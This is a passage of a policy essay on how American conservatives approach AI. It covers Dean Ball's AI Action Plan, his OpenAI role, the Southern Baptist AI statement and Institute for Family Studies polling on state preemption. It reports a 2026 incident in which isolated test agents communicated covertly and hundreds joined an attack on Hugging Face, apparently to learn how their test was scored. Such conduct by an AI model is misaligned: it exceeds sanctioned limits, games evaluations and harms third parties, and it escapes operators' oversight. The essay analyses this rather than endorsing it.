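Ball spent about five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, which appeared that July. Three senior officials, including Sacks, signed its introduction, so the plan is not a statement of Ball's personal views. He said he had tried to "thread the needle" between the technology optimists and the populists in Trump's coalition.

Much of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is about removing obstacles to AI. Axios (2025) reported that the plan allowed industry to move as fast as it wanted. The plan told agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain funds, although it said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. It called for removing references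 to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that Ball had criticized in 2024.

The same document contains a substantial safety program. Its strictest measure would require any institution with federal research funding to order DNA from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences and verify their customers, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on assurances of compliance. Ball had worked on the screening rules and knows that people can evade them, so he also wants constant monitoring for new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production.

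The AI Action Plan gave the leading role in model testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would work with developers to find out whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related cybersecurity threats. Federal agencies would also revise their cyberattack response plans to cover failures of AI systems.

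The AI Action Plan acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to study how models work, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. The stated purpose was to make AI reliable enough for national defense, but the same research would also help people worried about losing control of AI.

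The two halves of the plan conflict less than they seem to, because the government would do most of the safety work itself. This is also the plan's main weakness, since a developer could decline to have its model tested, and a laboratory without federal funding could buy DNA from a careless supplier. The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to reconcile with its biosecurity section, because a developer cannot recall a model once it is public or stop users from removing its safeguards.

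Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had written partly for future readers, hoping that officials would reread the plan and see more in it once they took advanced AI more seriously. Eleven months after publication, he thought the government had done 30 to 40 percent of what he wanted. He complained that senior officials had ignored the plan's spirit, above all when they imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had already told him they feared the Americans would turn the models off whenever they got angry.

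He also admitted that the plan had probably missed children's safety. In the 80,000 Hours interview he discussed a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself after hundreds of exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide. By his account, neither SB 1047 nor the plan mentioned children's safety. Ball took this as evidence that regulators cannot predict which harms will matter. He said he blamed people only for writing bad predictions into law, not for making them.

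A parent could draw the opposite conclusion, that companies should have had to look for such harms before releasing the product. Ball thought many of the technical remedies would be the same as for bioweapons, since in both cases a company has to monitor conversations, set clear limits and decide when to alert a person. He thought protecting children was in some ways harder, because a company that finds someone building a bioweapon should call the FBI, but it is less obvious whom to call about a suicidal teenager.

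### Concentration of power and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Ball became head of Strategic Futures, a new team at OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) called concentration of power the largest and most serious risk in the long run. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the government, and workers to pay taxes. Because many of these people could refuse, rulers had to bargain with them. If machines fight, administer and produce the wealth that governments tax, rulers may no longer have to bargain. Elections could continue while voters lost the power that had made rulers respect the results.

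Ball wants a balance of power in which no person, company or government can dominate the others. He opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because any malicious person could then harm millions. When an AI does something that could injure bystanders or damage their property, he wants people to be able to trace the act to a responsible person or organization. But he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He acknowledges in the essay that these aims are in tension, but does not settle how to combine them. The essay is mostly about the danger of a state that is too strong, while Hammond fears both that and a state that is too weak.

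He also wrote about danger that arises without malicious people, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Ball wrote that the incident showed agents could go beyond their tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not foreseen. He added that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control.

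This is a change of emphasis. In 2025 Ball had said that a rogue AI was unlikely to "just happen" and that someone would probably have to build one on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company. The break-in also weakens his reply to Beyer, since OpenAI had tried to limit what each agent knew and the agents shared information anyway. His doubts about a takeover are less affected, because agents can exceed their instructions to cheat on a test without becoming enemies of humanity. He gives no new probability for a takeover in the August essay.

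Others at OpenAI are more alarmed than Ball. Paul Christiano (2026), a longtime alignment researcher, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thinks AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then improve very rapidly. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected progress to stay gradual, but that he would "measure twice and cut once". He was even interested in having the Federal Trade Commission signal that companies could agree on a narrow slowdown without breaking antitrust law.

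If Christiano is right, the case for late regulation is weaker, because legislators might have only months to respond. Ball himself has identified another problem. He expects companies to make their most important decisions while they are using a model internally for research, before they release it. Rules that apply at release would come too late, and the public might not know that the model existed. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone outside the company can see that evidence. This strengthens the case for the disclosure rules that Ball supports, provided they cover internal use. He also objected to the administration's voluntary testing program because the intelligence agencies would keep its standards secret.

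In October 2026 Ball gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). It opens with the security flaws that frontier models had just found in the internet's core infrastructure. Ball warned that officials would make much of AI policy amid such emergencies, and he wanted to discuss where AI was leading in the longer run.

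The lecture is slightly at odds with his earlier views. In 2025 he said that humanity lost control of technology at least 200 years ago and that he felt at peace with a society that nobody steers, though he also said he refused to assume nothing could be done. But if people are to remain in charge of their institutions, someone will have to decide which tasks AI may not take over, which is hard to do by waiting.

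### The conflict of interest

Some critics think Ball's job compromises him. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks people moving between government and business, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) and listed his industry affiliation alongside his ties to the administration. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that OpenAI had recruited him ahead of its planned public offering. A company planning to go public gains from light regulation, and Ball had drafted the government's program for removing rules.

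Ball answered in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, before he started at OpenAI, that he could not think clearly about the frontier companies from outside. He believes they are becoming a new center of political and economic power, and that much of what matters about AI is visible only to people who work there. He said his team would be separate from OpenAI's lobbyists and that he would keep the right to publish his own opinions. OpenAI did not review the interview before its release, and his essays for the company carry a notice that they express only his views.

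His record partly supports him. He opposed SB 1047 and doubted rogue AI well before OpenAI hired him. He also defended Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, when the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", and said he would have resigned over that decision if he had still been in government. But colleagues and pay can influence even a writer who is free to publish, and an employee can avoid a subject without being told to. In 2025 Ball's example of dangerous corporate power was an OpenAI worth $50 trillion. In his August essay he wrote that no company should control the economy, but he did not name one.

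## Religious and family conservatives: the Southern Baptist statement and the Institute for Family Studies

Hammond and Ball argue from forecasts of what AI will be able to do, while religious conservatives start from a belief about what people are, which they think would hold however capable machines became. Southern Baptists applied that belief to AI in the ERLC's *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), more than three years before ChatGPT.

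Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, led the project with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reports that nearly 70 evangelicals signed the statement. They included J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention; Jim Daly, president of the ministry Focus on the Family; and Tripp Parker, a senior manager at Amazon.

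### The image of God

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image and gives them dominion, meaning authority over the rest of creation. The signers conclude that every person has "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency". Because this worth comes from God, it does not depend on what a person can do. The signers apply the doctrine in twelve articles, each containing affirmations and denials, to subjects such as medicine, sexuality, work, privacy, war and public policy.

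The signers of the Southern Baptist statement deny that AI will ever equal people in worth or dignity, whereas a superintelligence would be worth more than any person if human worth rested on intelligence. They also deny that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" human dominion, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). It follows that people should not hand their government over to a machine, even if it would rule well.

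The doctrine also makes people responsible for what AI does. In the articles on AI as a technology and on its relationship to humanity, the signers welcome innovation that relieves suffering and accept AI as an aid to moral reasoning. But they deny that the use of AI is morally neutral, or that people can give up their accountability to "any form of AI that will ever be created". They say God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they make. By this reasoning, OpenAI would be answerable for the attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody at OpenAI intended it.

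The article on war follows the same logic. The signers deny that people can delegate "human agency or moral culpability in war" to AI, and say that no nation or group has the right to use it for genocide, terrorism or torture, as quoted in Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019). This is the closest they come to discussing mass death. They establish who would be guilty, but that does not keep a terrorist from getting the tools.

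### Whether Christians should be afraid

The last article is about the future of AI. The signers admit that nobody can know that future, but write that "we do not fear what is to come", because God is omniscient and nothing people create can thwart his plan or "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". The preamble is firmer, stating that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development".

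These sentences allow for catastrophic risk from AI but leave very little room for existential risk. Christians have believed in God's sovereignty through many plagues and wars, and an engineered pandemic that killed millions would not contradict the article. But the article does seem to exclude the outcome Miller fears most, in which machines permanently replace humanity.

Even so, the statement has little to do with catastrophic risk. Thacker said AI presented "one of the greatest threats to human dignity that we'll ever face", but the danger he described was idolatry, and he compared AI to the golden calf the Israelites worshipped in Exodus. He also called the statement "not a fearful document". Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who wanted companies to be free to innovate without asking permission, praised its aim of reducing fear.

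David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, called the statement strong in theology but weaker on the practical problems of advanced technology. Parker thought it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI, a criticism that matters more for safety. Christians believe that everyone is inclined to do wrong, including engineers and officials, so they have a reason to limit the power of AI companies whatever they think of AI itself. The signers could have made more of this argument.

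### What evangelicals have said since

In 2023, messengers (voting delegates) at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI. They warned that new technologies could have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes", as quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope", meaning hope in God's final victory, without accepting it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. Such resolutions are not binding, but a former head of the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that they are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree.

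Other evangelicals have been more direct about loss of control. In May 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who both had ties to Trump, sent him the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They supported tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. None of the listed signers gave a position at the ERLC or the Southern Baptist Convention.

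The letter's one concrete proposal was an advisory council that would include religious leaders and ethicists. The letter also insisted that America must win the AI race, but did not say what should happen if winning required the machines it opposed. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk from AI, shared the letter with journalists. He saw it as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups.

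Those ties have continued. In October 2025 Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a declaration in Rome that AI must stay under human control, Christian Daily reported in *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The Future of Life Institute also recruited faith leaders for its call to prohibit superintelligence. The first signatories included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

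In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote to Congress that the decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). The Southern Baptist article on war states the same principle. The leaders also objected that the Pentagon's rule on human judgment is vague and that the secretary of defense can change it without asking Congress.

Southern Baptist bodies have mostly addressed more immediate concerns. In June 2026 denominational leaders issued guidance for pastors who use AI, according to Waggoner's *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry* (2026). In November Alabama Baptists adopted a resolution that again started from the belief that humans are made in the image of God. *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026) reports that they warned about deception, job losses and reliance on chatbots, and called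 for oversight.

Russell Moore, who was president of the ERLC when it released the 2019 statement, now sounds more alarmed. In a September 2026 column for Christianity Today, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) discussed the warning from heads of leading AI companies that their systems are almost beyond human control. The column carried the question "Why does no one care?" Moore was already worried in 2019, when he said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI.

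### The Institute for Family Studies

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) also wants people to answer for what their machines do, but in court. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), by two IFS researchers, concludes from a survey that Americans agree that a company offering "intelligence", human or artificial, takes on the moral and legal duties that go with it. Michael Toscano directs the institute's technology program.

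The harms that most concern IFS happen inside families. In Deseret News (2025), its researchers described the suicides of two boys, aged 14 and 16, after long involvement with chatbots. Ball had discussed the older boy's case when he admitted that the Action Plan had probably overlooked children's safety. Toscano and Stone also found "companion" apps rated for ages four and up in an app store, including one that featured an anime girl in a bikini.

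They treat work as a family matter too. In their survey, 38 percent of parents worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, and 27 percent of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their own job within two years. Voters without a college degree worried more.

IFS wants Congress to make companies liable for harm to children, and wants states to remain free to pass their own laws. The second demand brought it into conflict with the White House.

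### The fight over preemption

Preemption is a federal measure that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A later version would have let states regulate AI if they gave up certain federal funds for broadband and AI. On June 25, IFS published its first poll on the subject, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey 2025). The Senate then rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. The poll gave opponents a figure to cite, but there is no evidence that it changed any votes.

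In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defense bill. A leaked draft executive order would also have directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies responded with another poll, *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, and Toscano and Kim both publicly opposed the measure. Republican leaders failed for a second time to pass preemption.

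Trump then signed an order telling Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The order shifted the debate toward what federal rules should replace the state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, sent Congress a nine-part proposal, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a large bill. IFS published its biggest survey in January 2026. It focused on six states that had important elections coming or already had substantial AI laws. Five of the six were Republican.

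When the White House began to consider testing models before release that spring, IFS supported the change and published *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, went further and asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). In May, the prevailing view inside the White House was still that most state AI laws should be eliminated. The order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary, which fell well short of what the allies had requested.

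### What Republican voters think

IFS has built much of its campaign on surveys. YouGov conducted all of those below except the one in January 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toscano and Bailey, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favor; 44% of Trump voters opposed |
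| Deseret News, September 2025 | 2,000 voters | Which matters more: protecting children from AI-related harm, or growth of the tech industry | About 9 to 1 for protecting children |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | American voters | Support or oppose adding a provision to "a military spending bill" to block states from regulating AI | 57% opposed, 19% in favor; Trump voters 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure |
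| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Almost 6,200 Americans | Should Congress make AI companies liable for harm to children (one of many questions) | About 80% yes |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% in favor, 4% opposed; Trump voters 90% to 3% |

IFS campaigns on these issues and chooses its own poll questions. Few people like the sound of Washington "blocking" their state. A supporter of preemption would ask whether companies should follow one national standard or fifty different ones, and would probably find more support. Mentioning a military spending bill gave people another reason to object, although the November result was almost the same as June's.

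IFS also overstates what it found among Republicans. In its summary of the November poll, it claims that "majorities across parties" rejected preemption of state regulation, but only 43 percent of Trump voters did, and almost a third had no opinion. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70 percent were opposed.

The 9-to-1 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone would rank an industry's growth above the safety of children. IFS later counted the survey among its polls on preemption, but a person can want children protected and prefer to do it through a single federal law.

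The January survey included a better test. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one hypothetical candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Republican-aligned voters were less likely to vote for Republicans who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but more likely to do so in Democratic states.

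Federalism may explain the difference better than fear of AI does. A conservative in Utah may trust the state legislature, while one in California may welcome the federal government overruling theirs. Whatever the reason, the result contradicts the survey's claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" help a candidate. Toscano and Stone also warn readers to be somewhat skeptical of people's reports of how they would change their vote.

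They describe Americans as skeptical of accelerationism, and 71 percent of their respondents called AI either concerning or a big threat. But when they showed people an unattributed quotation from Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies could win, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. More people, 44 percent, agreed with a statement by Hawley that AI works against "the working man." Many voters apparently dislike AI but still want America to lead in it, much like the pastors who wrote to Trump.

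In the May 2026 poll, Trump voters supported vetting more than Harris voters did, by 90 percent to 79, but the question presented vetting as a White House proposal. When IFS asked about safety tests without mentioning the White House, the two groups were equally supportive. Some of the Republican enthusiasm was probably loyalty to Trump, and it might fade if he called the danger a hoax.

### Children's safety and catastrophic risk

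Voters seem to want both to protect children and to prevent catastrophes. In January Toscano and Stone asked when an AI company should face "major financial fines or penalties". Seventy percent chose a case in which AI persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent chose one in which it gives instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent chose one in which it goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Only 43 percent would penalize a company for giving a student incorrect study help. Voters in the Republican states tended to be stricter than voters nationally on the gravest cases. In May, 88 percent wanted tests for national security and 87 percent for the well-being of children and families.

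In practice, the fight over preemption linked child safety with catastrophic risk. A general ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation would have threatened both state rules on chatbots for children and California's SB 53, the disclosure law on catastrophic risk. By defending the child-safety rules, IFS also helped defend SB 53. Congress could break this alliance by letting states keep their child-safety laws while blocking their other AI laws. Family groups would then have to decide whether rules for frontier models were worth defending separately.

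The two concerns are most likely to compete over testing. IFS asked voters about 11 kinds of harm, from cyberattacks to scams and damage to mental health, and majorities supported testing for all of them. It complains that the policy establishment cares more about protecting "elite institutions" than families. But experts can check in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyberattack, while its effect on a family may appear only after months of ordinary use. An office responsible for all 11 harms could easily become the kind of agency Ball criticized in 2024, with so many purposes that it never addresses the hardest technical questions.

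Liability, the remedy IFS stresses most, is also better suited to its own concerns than to catastrophic risks. A company that pays damages after its chatbot harms a child stays in business and has a reason to fix the product. But as Ball conceded, the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. The pre-release testing that IFS endorsed in May would do more to prevent such a disaster, provided companies could not opt out.
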